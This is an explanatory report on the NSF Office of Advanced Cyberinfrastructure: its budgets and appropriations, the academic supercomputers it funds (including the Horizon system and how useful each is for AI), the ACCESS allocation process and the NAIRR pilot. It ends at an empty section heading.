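# The NSF Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure as a funder of academic AI computing in the United States

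## What is the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, and how much money does it have?

The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (OAC) is the part of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that pays for computers, data systems and networks shared by researchers across the country. NSF is the federal agency that supports basic research and education outside medicine, mostly through awards to universities. It divides its work among directorates, each responsible for a group of disciplines. OAC belongs to the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

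The office pays universities to buy and operate supercomputers, and runs none itself. The best-known university centres that do this are the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center and the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

"Cyberinfrastructure" is NSF's word for shared research computing: computers, data storage, networks, software and the people who run them. Three other terms recur in this report. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Most AI work runs on GPUs because training and running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which GPUs do well. A petaflop is a speed of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. The figure means little unless the precision of the arithmetic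 is also given, because a chip can do far more operations a second on the lower-precision numbers often used in AI than on the 64-bit numbers traditionally used in physical simulations. The same machine can therefore have a much higher petaflop rating for AI than for simulation. An allocation is a grant of computing hours on a shared machine, for which the researcher neither receives nor pays money.

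### What the office pays for

OAC serves scientists in every field, while CISE's four other divisions mainly fund research on computing itself, such as algorithms, networks and AI methods. In the fiscal 2023 plan, OAC was narrowly the largest of the five units, with $249.19 million out of $1,035.90 million, according to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of the agency's 2025 budget request. NSF classed $151.80 million of OAC's share as infrastructure, $75.09 million as research and $22.30 million as education.

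Supercomputers and related services made up at most two-fifths of OAC's budget in the same 2023 plan. NSF put its advanced computing systems and services at $99.5 million: $12 million for leadership-class computing (machines for the few research problems too large for anything else NSF funds), $50 million for other systems, and $37.5 million for coordination and user support. Some of that money may have come from outside OAC.

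The rest covers a wide range of work. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), a talk by the office's then director, lists software and data services, campus and regional networks, cybersecurity and workforce training alongside advanced computing. *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026), a January 2026 talk by an OAC programme officer, gives two examples. One OAC award supports the network that carries images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile, to a laboratory in California. Under a campus programme with 416 awards and subawards to date, recipients share a fifth of their computing and storage with users elsewhere. Apon counted more than 25,000 researchers and students using resources that OAC supports.

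### From a 2003 panel to an office in CISE

NSF has funded supercomputer centres at universities since the 1980s. The idea of a single office for all shared computing came from a 2003 report by an advisory panel chaired by Daniel Atkins of the University of Michigan. The panel argued that science had come to depend on computing, data, networks and technical staff, much as an industrial economy depends on roads and power lines, and it asked for about $1 billion a year in new money.

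NSF set up a separate Office of Cyberinfrastructure in 2005, reporting to the agency's director, and Atkins became its head the following year. In 2012 NSF ended the office's independence by moving it into CISE, where it became the Division of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. It had its present name by 2017. OAC's annual budget has never come close to the panel's figure of $1 billion and is now about a quarter of it, before adjusting for inflation.

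When the office answered to the NSF director, it could ask for money on behalf of every science. Since moving into CISE, it has had to share the directorate's budget with computer scientists who want grants for their own research, although most of the office's users may be chemists, astronomers or engineers.

NSF was reorganising again at the start of 2026. Apon told the January audience that the changes would affect CISE but that OAC would stay together as an office, with different operations and support staff. NSF was also merging its calls for proposals into fewer, broader programmes.

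Katie Antypas was director of the office in April 2025, with Amy Walton as deputy. In January 2026 Apon announced that Ed Walker would become "the federal staff head of OAC" and that Walton would move up to the CISE front office. The same slide still listed Antypas among the office's staff. The change had not yet taken effect, and "federal staff head" may not be the same post as director, so it is unclear whether Walker has replaced Antypas.

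### How money reaches a computer

Each year the President requests a sum, and Congress then appropriates one that may be very different. NSF makes awards from the appropriation, and universities spend those awards, often over several years. The research money also lasts more than a year. The appropriation text in the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), part of the 2027 budget, would keep that year's research funds available until 30 September 2028. The appropriation for a given year therefore may not match what NSF awarded or what universities spent in that year.

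Congress appropriates NSF's money by account and usually doesn't divide it further. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists six accounts, two of which matter here. The Research and Related Activities account pays for OAC's ordinary programmes. After Congress has acted, NSF draws up a plan that divides this account among the directorates, and CISE's share has to cover OAC and the four divisions. NSF therefore mostly decides OAC's budget, within a total that Congress sets.

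NSF's construction account, Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction, pays for building projects that cost more than $100 million. One of them is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, whose main computer is called Horizon. To get this money, a project has to pass conceptual, preliminary and final design reviews by outside experts. The computing facility also went before the National Science Board, NSF's governing body. It entered the design stage in July 2019 and received its construction award five years later, in July 2024, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

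An OAC programme officer oversees the facility, but its construction money is not part of OAC's budget. Totals for the office's spending on computing can therefore differ considerably depending on whether they include Horizon.

One risk specific to the construction account is that NSF may be unable to use money Congress has appropriated for it. For fiscal 2025, Congress put $234 million into the account and labelled it emergency funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump decided that the purpose was not an emergency and cancelled the money, so NSF could not use any of it. NSF's plan for that year shows only $23.4 million in the account.

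NSF expects Horizon's facility to cost about $40 million a year to run, which would be roughly a sixth of OAC's present budget if the office had to pay for it alone. In the 2027 request, NSF's table of operating costs for major facilities covers telescopes, ships and polar stations. It has no line for Horizon's facility, although the facility is due to enter service during that fiscal year.

The last step is the award, and its legal form determines how much say NSF has in the project afterward. With a standard grant, NSF approves a proposal, pays, and reads the reports. NSF uses a cooperative agreement when it expects to stay involved, so that it can hold reviews, set milestones and discuss changes of plan with the recipient during the project. This suits a national computing service better than a grant, since thousands of people outside the recipient university depend on the service.

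### Fiscal 2025

The clearest recent figures for OAC's own money come from a slide in Apon's talk. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, the office's programmes made about 380 award actions totalling $249 million, with $103 million in cooperative agreements and $146 million in standard grants. These included 21 EAGER awards, which are small grants for early and risky ideas. Apon noted separately that the Leadership-Class Computing Facility was funded from the construction account.

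Cooperative agreements accounted for 41 per cent of the money. The average award action was about $650,000, but awards range from small exploratory grants to funding for national services. An award action is not always a new project, because NSF often pays out a long award in instalments.

Fiscal 2024 was similar, with Antypas reporting about $245 million in 440 awards. The plan for 2023 was $249.19 million, so the office's funding barely changed over three years, while prices rose and demand for AI computing grew quickly. NSF requested $279.19 million for OAC in 2025, an increase of $30 million. CISE sought the same amount that year for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers and teachers access to AI computing. OAC ended the year about $30 million short of the request.

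### Requests and appropriations, 2024 to 2027

The table compares the requests with the amounts that followed, in millions of dollars. Congress does not normally set amounts for CISE or OAC, so in place of an "enacted" column the table shows NSF's planned amount for CISE and the value of the year's awards for OAC.

| Fiscal year | NSF: request | NSF: enacted | CISE: request | CISE: NSF's plan | OAC: request | OAC: awards |
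|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11,354.7 | 9,060.0 | – | 989.4 | – | about 245 |
| 2025 | 10,183.0 | 9,060.0 (8,826.0 after the cancellation) | 1,067.6 | 932.7 | 279.2 | 249 |
| 2026 | 3,903.2 | 8,750.0 | 346.3 | – | – | – |
| 2027 | 3,963.2 | none yet | 346.3 | – | – | – |

The NSF and CISE figures come from NSF's 2027 request, the CISE chapter of its 2025 request, and the table *Research Infrastructure (RI) Funding, by Account and Activity* in its 2026 request. The OAC award totals come from Antypas and Apon. Dashes mark amounts that these documents do not list. NSF's totals cover only discretionary money, which Congress votes on each year. For 2027 the administration also asked for $900 million in mandatory funds, all for an Antarctic research ship, and the $4.86 billion request reported in headlines includes that money.

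The White House asked for more than Congress would give NSF for 2024 and 2025, but for 2026 the Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion, a cut of 57 per cent. Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), published by an association of social science organisations, puts the cut at 3.4 per cent from 2025. The drop is under 1 per cent when measured against the $8.83 billion that NSF could use in 2025 after losing the construction money. The research account stayed level at $7.18 billion, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary of the act, and the construction account received the $251 million requested.

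In April 2026 the administration asked for nearly the same cut again. It requested $346.27 million for CISE in 2027, the same amount as in its 2026 request and 63 percent below the $932.72 million in the 2025 plan. The amounts for biology and engineering also match the 2026 request. The budget office appears to have reused much of the rejected request.

The cut would not fall evenly within CISE. NSF divides the directorate's 2027 money by purpose and gives no figure for OAC:

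| CISE funding, $ millions | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 744.37 | 236.77 | −68.2% |
| Education | 52.32 | 13.31 | −74.6% |
| Infrastructure | 136.03 | 96.19 | −29.3% |

Infrastructure would lose the least, which helps OAC somewhat because the office accounted for almost four-fifths of what CISE classed as infrastructure in 2023. NSF also named the NAIRR among CISE's key investments for 2027. But the whole directorate would have $96 million for infrastructure, far less than the $152 million that OAC alone had for it in 2023. If NSF cut OAC in proportion to CISE, the office's budget would fall from $249 million in 2025 to about $92 million.

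NSF put CISE's infrastructure at $234.15 million in the 2024 plan and $136.03 million in 2025, but OAC's awards did not fall between those two years. Some of the difference may come from a change in what NSF counts as infrastructure. The 29 per cent cut is measured from the lower 2025 figure.

The construction account is the exception to the general cut. The 2027 request includes $172.95 million in discretionary money for it, of which $81.45 million would go to the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. The administration was proposing to finish the country's largest academic computer while cutting more than half the budget of the directorate whose office oversees it.

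### The 2027 appropriation in December 2026

Congress has again declined to follow the request, although its two chambers are far apart. In spring 2026 a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF, 20 per cent below the 2026 level, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. The full House Appropriations Committee advanced the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to the American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

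The House bill would cut NSF's combined research and education funding by nearly $1.7 billion from its 2026 level of $8.11 billion. The University of Washington reports a smaller decrease of $736 million, to $6.44 billion, for the research account alone. But the bill would also move NSF's education programmes into that account, and in 2026 they had $938 million of their own. FABBS also objects that the transfer masks a significant cut to research. For construction, the House bill matches the administration's $172.95 million.

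The Senate's Republican-led Appropriations Committee published its draft in November, after a long delay. The draft includes a modest increase for NSF (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without an appropriation for NSF. The agency is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies near the previous year's rate. The House cleared it on 1 September, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, and it expires on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that negotiations continued in the session after the midterm elections. In early December, NSF still had no settled figure for the year. OAC will learn its own budget later than the rest of the agency, because NSF can't divide the research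 account among its directorates until it knows the total.

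## Which supercomputers has the office paid for, and how useful are they for AI?

NSF funds supercomputers through competitions. It publishes a call describing the kind of machine it wants and the most it will pay. University centres propose designs, usually developed with a manufacturer such as Dell or HPE, and outside experts review the bids. The winning centre buys the machine and runs it for researchers across the country. NSF normally funds the hardware and its operation separately, because several years of staff, electricity and repairs can cost as much as the computer.

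NSF has paid about $10 million for the hardware of each of OAC's ordinary machines, and has funded each to run for about five years. To continue after that, a centre has to win another competition. This lets NSF move its money to a better bidder, but centres have trouble keeping skilled staff, and users may have to adapt their programs to a different machine at a different university. NSF's largest machines have also changed hosts. The University of Illinois ran NSF's leadership-class system, Blue Waters, from 2013, and in 2018 NSF gave the award for its successor to the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC).

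### The smaller systems

The table lists the main NSF-funded systems used for AI, apart from Frontera and Horizon. Their GPUs are made by Nvidia, whose data-centre generations run from the V100 (2017) through the A100 and H100 to Blackwell, which Horizon uses. A GH200 combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU, and the A40 is a cheaper chip designed largely for graphics.

| System | Host | Opened | Main GPUs |
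|---|---|---|---|
| Expanse | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 2020 | 208 V100 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 2021 | 192 V100, with 80 H100 added later |
| Anvil | Purdue University | 2022 | 64 A100, with 84 H100 added later |
| Delta | National Center for Supercomputing Applications | 2022 | about 400 A100 and 400 A40 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications | 2024 | about 600 GH200 |
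| Vista | TACC | 2024 | 600 GH200 |

These counts date from 2025 or earlier, and the centres may have added or retired equipment since. NSF usually funds a machine for five years. Expanse and Bridges-2 have both reached the end of that period, and it is unclear how much longer either will run.

Only DeltaAI and Vista were built mainly for AI. NSF paid for Vista through a supplement to TACC's Frontera award. TACC's director describes Vista as a bridge between Frontera and Horizon (Stanzione, 2026, *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*). TACC has used Vista to adapt software for Horizon, and in early 2026 it added a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs for this work.

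A $10 million award now buys much less than it did. In *Horizon*, an August 2026 talk, Stanzione (2026) put the price of a node (one server in a cluster) with four Blackwell GPUs at about $120,000. For 20 years TACC had paid $6,000 to $8,000 for a node in a big cluster, though most of those nodes had no GPUs. At the new price, $10 million would buy about 330 GPUs, with nothing left for storage, networking or cooling.

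### Frontera

In fiscal 2017, NSF requested proposals for the first phase of a leadership-class facility. It awarded TACC $60 million in 2018 to buy Frontera, which opened the next year. The award also paid TACC to plan the second phase, so the competition for Frontera largely decided who would build Horizon.

Frontera has a peak speed of 39 petaflops at 64-bit precision and draws about 6 megawatts. When it opened, it ranked fifth on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It has 8,368 nodes with ordinary processors (CPUs) and only 90 with GPUs, four in each and 360 in total.

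This design suited the scientists who used it. Programs that simulate weather, earthquakes or galaxies often contain decades of code written for CPUs, and moving them to GPUs can require rewriting large parts. Feliciano Giustino's group at UT Austin, which simulates materials, spent three years moving its program to GPUs, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science*. The program then ran 30 times as fast on Vista's GPUs, but few research groups can spare three years for such work.

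Frontera's design was poorly suited to AI training. CPUs are slow at multiplying the large tables of numbers that training involves, and Frontera's GPUs were workstation chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and training it needs several times as much. Researchers could split a model across many GPUs, but Frontera had only 360 to serve the entire country.

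### The Leadership-Class Computing Facility

NSF treats Horizon, Frontera's successor, as a scientific facility, like a telescope, and is paying for it from the agency's construction account. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, puts the authorised cost at $457.4 million in *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026). That is the maximum for the whole construction project, including software, education programmes and equipment at partner sites as well as Horizon. It excludes the earlier design work.

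NSF plans to run the facility for five years, with a possible renewal for five more. TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility* describes an operating model "on a multi-decade scale", but NSF has made no commitment past ten years. It would decide whether to go beyond that after a study by the National Academies or a similar body.

Four partner centres will have equipment of their own:

- The Atlanta University Center Consortium, a group of historically Black colleges, will train students in data science and computing.
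- The National Center for Supercomputing Applications will test new AI chips on scientific programs.
- The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center will hold copies of published data archives and work on protected data.
- The San Diego Supercomputer Center will work on AI within scientific workflows, and on very large streams of data from instruments.

Ohio State University contributes networking software, and Cornell University contributes training material. NSF expected the partner centres to start buying equipment in 2026, so they are well behind Horizon.

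The main computer, Horizon, is in a commercial data centre in Round Rock, north of Austin, where TACC rents 32,000 square feet from Sabey Data Centers. When TACC chose the site in 2024, Stanzione explained that AI had pushed commercial data centres towards the liquid cooling and dense racks that supercomputers need. A rack of Horizon's GPUs draws about 215 kilowatts, and Stanzione estimates about 13 megawatts for the whole machine, twice what Frontera uses. NSF puts the cost of closing the facility at zero, because TACC would return the rented hall to Sabey and keep the computer.

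The project was exposed to the loss of the 2025 emergency money because it was funded through the construction account. NSF replaced the money with unspent funds from earlier years, mostly from Antarctic buildings that it had dropped from another project. The computing facility received $69.42 million of this. According to GAO, the uncertainty still delayed major purchases into fiscal 2026, and TACC then had to buy in a much worse market. Stanzione reported in August that the price of memory for Horizon's CPU nodes had risen from $9.5 million to $95 million in eight months. That increase is larger than the $71.6 million the project had estimated for all its remaining risks in July 2025. Stanzione said TACC needed the project's contingency budget and was glad to have it, as none of TACC's earlier NSF projects had included one.

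### Horizon's hardware

Horizon has two parts, which TACC is installing one after the other. The first has about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* lists 1,000 nodes with four GPUs each, while Stanzione's slides describe the same GPUs as 2,000 nodes with two each. Each GPU has about 185 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times as much as a Frontera GPU. Every GPU node has two 800-gigabit network connections, and all the nodes can communicate at full speed at once, which matters when one training run is spread over hundreds of GPUs. The machine also has about 400 petabytes of solid-state storage.

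The second part will have 4,752 nodes with Nvidia's new Vera CPUs and no GPUs, so it will be of little use for training large models. Schopf (2026) reported in *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* that TACC put 60 per cent of its hardware spending into CPUs, which would supply only about 20 per cent of the performance. At constant prices, TACC could have bought about 10,000 GPUs if it had spent all the hardware money on them, but it would have needed far more power and cooling.

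TACC chose this split because it designed Horizon around a set of research applications it expected to run, and Schopf reported that only about 40 per cent of them were likely to use GPUs by 2026. Of the 20 applications on Schopf's list, only Grover, which detects misinformation, is mainly an AI project. Most of the others simulate physical systems. TACC also uses these applications as acceptance tests, so it will judge the machine largely by how well it runs simulations. NSF held its design reviews between 2020 and April 2023, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A panel choosing applications today would probably include more AI.

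Some of the university's new GPUs are not for national use. More than 1,000 are reserved for UT's own Center for Generative AI, and the state legislature gave $20 million towards the university's AI hardware, according to UT News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. It is unclear from the announcement whether any of the reserved GPUs are among Horizon's 4,000.

### What "10 times" and "100 times" measure

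When NSF announced the facility in 2024, it promised 10 times Frontera's performance for simulation and more than 100 times for AI. The AI figure is higher mainly because AI can compute with less precise numbers.

A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number only about three, and a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. A simulation may run for millions of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can build up and ruin the answer. Training an AI model consists of many small, noisy corrections, so a little more noise from rounding usually does no harm. Circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller than those for long numbers, so a chip can hold far more of them. Nvidia also gives much of the space on its GPUs to circuits that only multiply tables of short numbers.

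TACC's ratings for the GPU part of Horizon show how much difference this makes:

| Precision | Typical use | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | simulation | 160 |
| 32-bit | simulation, some AI | 320 |
| 16-bit | training AI models | 20,000 |
| 8-bit | training and running AI models | 40,000 |
| 4-bit | running trained models | 80,000 |

The same GPUs are 125 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64 bits, but the 16-bit figure overstates the speed available for most training. It comes to 5 petaflops per GPU, which matches Nvidia's rating for "sparse" arithmetic, where the chip skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Most training can't use sparse arithmetic, and the rating without it is half as high.

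The tenfold claim for simulation is harder to confirm because published figures for Horizon's speed differ. TACC's public web page for the machine, *Horizon*, gives 360 petaflops, about nine times Frontera's 39. A university press release, *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026), gives 140 petaflops for the GPUs and projects 180 for the finished machine, less than five times Frontera's speed. The user guide's figures imply about 220 petaflops, with 160 from the GPUs and about 60 from the CPUs.

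The estimates probably differ because they count performance differently, since TACC did not cut the number of processors between them. With a technique called the Ozaki method, a GPU can emulate 64-bit multiplication by splitting each number into several short ones, multiplying those on its fast low-precision circuits and adding up the results. The user guide gives about 288 petaflops for the GPUs using this method. Adding the CPUs brings the total to about 350, close to the figure on the web page. The method works for multiplying large tables of numbers, so simulations that rely mainly on other operations gain little from it.

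Peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a simulation will run, because many programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. TACC expects scientific applications to run 15 to 20 times as fast on Horizon as on Frontera. That may hold for programs that use GPUs well. Other programs will depend on the Vera CPU nodes, each of which TACC rates at a little over three times the performance of a Frontera node. Horizon will have fewer CPU nodes than Frontera, so together they will have only about 1.7 times Frontera's capacity.

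Neither NSF nor TACC has published the test behind the AI figure, but a hundredfold gain is plausible. Horizon has 11 times as many GPUs as Frontera, and each is far faster at the arithmetic used in AI. Frontera is also a low baseline. DeltaAI and Vista together already have about 1,200 GPUs one generation older than Horizon's. For AI researchers who use those systems, Horizon is a large improvement, but far less than a hundredfold one.

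### Horizon in December 2026

Horizon's GPUs opened to early users on 17 November 2026. They reached 132 petaflops on Linpack, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 list, and ranked 24th in the world. That made Horizon the fastest academic machine in the United States. VISION at Texas A&M University held that title in June, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026). Horizon's CPU nodes are due in early 2027. TACC's user guide, updated on 25 November, described full production as still to come, and one of the three main file systems was not yet available to early users.

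Horizon opened later than TACC had planned. An earlier version of TACC's web page listed production for spring 2026. In November 2025, The Next Platform's *TACC's "Horizon" Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* forecast full production by summer 2026. In May 2026, about half the GPU racks were running, and Schopf expected the first public use around July. TACC later moved the early-user period to late summer, but missed that date too.

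Cooling caused much of the delay in 2026. Installing the cooling doors on 28 GPU racks took ten weeks, and TACC rented chillers to make up for missing parts. Small parts were also hard to get. Stanzione described a supplier that had 20,000 pipe flanges in stock at 10 a.m. and none at noon, with a four-month wait for more. On 10 August, all 4,000 GPUs were on site and 3,856 had power and cooling, but only 3,072 had passed their tests.

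Horizon is still within its official schedule. NSF allowed 34 months from July 2024, which runs to May 2027, plus a year for problems. GAO gives a completion date of March 2028, which includes what remains of that year. But an AI machine loses value while it is being built. Blackwell GPUs were already in wide commercial use when Horizon's arrived, and Nvidia was due to release its next generation before Horizon was complete.

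NSF estimates that operating the facility will cost $40 million a year, so ten years of operations would cost nearly as much as construction. Under NSF's rules, this money comes from the research account and depends on the funds being available. TACC calls Horizon the first of the facility's systems and has described the Round Rock site as a home for later ones, but NSF's 2027 request includes no cost or date for a second machine. Frontera was seven years old when Horizon opened. If Horizon has to last the full ten years, its GPUs will end up several generations out of date for AI, although its CPUs may still be useful for simulation.

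## How do researchers get computing time, and what did the national AI resource add?

NSF expects universities to allocate at least 90 per cent of the capacity of the ordinary supercomputers it funds to researchers nationwide through open peer review. The time is free, and since September 2022 it has mostly been allocated by ACCESS, an OAC-funded programme that serves about 20,000 researchers and students, by Apon's count. Frontera is an exception, with a separate competition run by TACC. AI researchers have had a second route since January 2024, when NSF launched the NAIRR as a pilot.

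### From XSEDE to ACCESS

From 2011 to 2022, the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment (XSEDE), a single project led by the University of Illinois, handled applications, user support, training and security for NSF's machines. Lizanne DeStefano, an evaluator at Georgia Tech, described it as a top-down model with one awardee and 19 subcontractors. NSF awarded XSEDE $121 million in 2011 and $110 million in 2016 for a second five-year phase.

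NSF then split the work into five separately managed services: allocations, user support, operations, measurement, and moving new software into routine use. Its call for proposals, *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem* (2021), offered $57.5 million for them. Measurement was already a separate project in XSEDE's time. NSF argued that the services had to be able to keep up with fast changes in technology and research needs. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2022) gave another reason for the split, to reach research groups that had made little use of national machines. Separate awards should also let NSF replace one weak team without disturbing the others, although all the ACCESS awards end on the same day.

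The awards totaled $52 million over five years. Operations received $20 million and allocations $7.5 million (Chiacchia, 2022), and a coordination office received $5 million (Georgia Tech, 2022). That leaves about $19.5 million for user support and measurement. The software service is not among the awards.

ACCESS therefore costs about $10 million a year, less than half what XSEDE cost in its second phase. Some of the saving came from cutting back the help given to researchers. XSEDE employed specialists who could spend months improving one research group's programs. ACCESS relies more on matching researchers with student teams, mentors and outside experts. The heaviest users also have fewer chances to apply, because the ACCESS review panel meets twice a year, while XSEDE's met quarterly.

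Researchers with modest computing needs gained the most. They can now get computing time by submitting only an abstract, usually within two weeks, and graduate students can lead their own projects. Under XSEDE, most students had to apply through a supervisor.

### One application, step by step

DeltaAI is the AI machine at the University of Illinois. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*, most of its computing time is allocated through ACCESS, in units of one hour on one H100 GPU.

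Project leaders in any field can use ACCESS if they work or study at a US university, nonprofit or company and will publish their results. Since September 2025, each user has also needed an institutional email address that matches their employer or university, which excludes retired and self-employed researchers. Researchers don't need a grant, but those without one can have only a single research project, and reviewers assess its scientific merit. ACCESS doesn't repeat this assessment if a funding agency has already reviewed the science.

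Next the student chooses one of four tiers. The credit limits below come from ACCESS's *Use credits*, and the last column converts them into time on DeltaAI.

| Tier | Credit limit | What the applicant writes | Who reviews it | H100-hours on DeltaAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | an abstract | allocations staff | about 3,000 |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | one page | allocations staff | about 11,250 |
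| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | three to five pages | members of an expert committee | about 22,500 |
| Maximize | none; awarded in machine hours | a full proposal | the whole committee, twice a year | no fixed limit |

A credit is worth roughly an hour on one CPU core, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and a GPU-hour uses many credits. The DeltaAI rate can be worked out from Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI*, which directs anyone needing less than 11,250 H100-hours to the Explore or Discover tier. Dividing Discover's 1.5 million credits by 11,250 gives 133 credits per H100-hour. The same page treats an H100-hour as worth two hours on the older A100, so an A100-hour uses about 67 credits. That is close to the rate on Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, where GPU machines use two credits per core-hour and a machine with 32 cores and a whole A100 uses 64 credits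 an hour. Since March 2025, the centres have been able to reset their own rates to attract work to machines with time to spare, according to ACCESS's *Announcements*.

Graduate students can lead only Explore and Discover projects, so this student applies for Discover. ACCESS issues half the credits, 750,000, at the start. The student can exchange them for about 5,600 H100-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 29 days. ACCESS issues the other half after the student submits a progress report of up to three pages.

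To get computing time, the student has to exchange the credits for hours on a specific machine. The centre that runs the machine can approve the exchange, or reduce or refuse it if the machine is unsuitable or too busy. The student can divide the credits among several machines. Any time left at the end of the project is lost.

Even then the student has to queue. According to ACCESS, jobs in the standard A100 queue on Delta, DeltaAI's sister machine, waited an average of 5.1 hours in the 30 days to 26 October 2026, and the longest wait shown was about 30 hours. Jobs in that queue can run for at most 48 hours, so a student with a longer training run has to save its progress and queue again.

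The credit limits apply to the whole life of a grant, and one grant can never draw more than the Accelerate limit of 3 million. Over a five-year grant, 22,500 H100-hours is enough to run one GPU about half the time. At the A100 rate, the same credits provide about 45,000 hours. Meta used about four times as many, 184,320 A100-hours, to train the smallest of its Llama 2 language models in 2023.

Groups that need more have to apply for Maximize. A committee of volunteer experts judges whether the methods and research plan justify the hours requested, without considering how much time is available. If the approved requests far exceed what the machines can supply, staff cut them by a formula that takes more from large requests than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants.

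In the round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS gave more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours to 90 projects. The average project got 90 per cent of what it requested, and ACCESS reported that it had capacity to award more. The GPU time averages about 44,000 hours a project, but many projects probably used no GPUs, so the average for those that did would be higher. Researchers who could write a full proposal did well in that round, but the figures are two years old and exclude anyone who never applied.

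### The NAIRR pilot

ACCESS allocates machines that already exist, and NSF paid for most of them. The NAIRR was meant to buy a great deal more. In 2020 Congress ordered a task force, co-chaired by NSF and the White House science office, to plan it. The task force's final report, in January 2023, estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including about $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. The organisation running the programme would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million.

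Congress did not provide the money for the NAIRR. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot with its existing resources, and NSF launched one in January 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the NAIRR.

NSF leads the National AI Research Resource pilot. OAC-funded machines supplied much of the computing, including Delta, DeltaAI, Vista, Frontera, Anvil and Bridges-2. The Department of Energy contributed time on Summit, then a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on experimental AI hardware at Argonne. By NSF's count, 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits were taking part by September 2025. The companies offered cloud computing, access to their AI models, software and training.

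A project can combine these sources. Apon describes a group at Iowa State University that used Frontera and Nvidia's cloud to build a tool for identifying crop pests. A Northeastern University group with a National Institutes of Health grant used Microsoft's cloud to detect aneurysms in brain scans. Researchers apply through one website, and reviewers consider requests for DeltaAI year-round.

Very little of this was new federal cash. The pilot relied on "voluntary in-kind contributions", according to the NAIRR Pilot's slides. At the launch, Nvidia valued the services it was contributing at $30 million and Microsoft valued its at $20 million, but NSF never received that money. A company's price for an hour of cloud computing can be well above what the hour costs it to provide, and a donor can stop giving. After the first year, researchers were using 80 per cent of the partner resources, according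 to the same slides.

NSF had already paid for its machines in the NAIRR pilot, and most also serve ACCESS, so an hour on DeltaAI that goes to a NAIRR project is unavailable to ACCESS users. The pilot's additions were the company services, time on other agencies' machines, and an easier way for AI researchers and teachers to get computing time. ACCESS now sends researchers who want commercial cloud time to the NAIRR.

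### How many projects?

NSF measures the pilot's reach mainly by counting projects. The totals have roughly doubled since September 2025, but they don't all count the same thing. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts research teams and students. The highest figure, which also includes educators, comes from *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

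| Date | Total since launch | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 400 | research teams | NSF |
| January 2026 | over 620 | projects | Apon |
| Spring 2026 | over 600 | research teams, with 6,000 students counted separately | NSF |
| September 2026 | over 800 | research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | about 900 | research teams and educators | Bruch |

The figure of 400 covered the pilot's first 18 months, so it was already a little out of date when NSF published it. If teams and projects are roughly the same thing, the pilot grew steadily, adding about 22 projects a month during that period and nearly 30 a month afterward.

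The totals are cumulative, so a project that finished in 2024 still counts in 2026. They also count each project once, whatever its size. NSF's examples include both a small start-up allocation that a Cornell group used to test whether AI models could untie knots in a simulation and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that will let researchers across the country examine the inner workings of large language models. Judging how much computing the NAIRR has supplied requires the number of GPU-hours delivered and the number of applications refused or cut.

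### The operations centre

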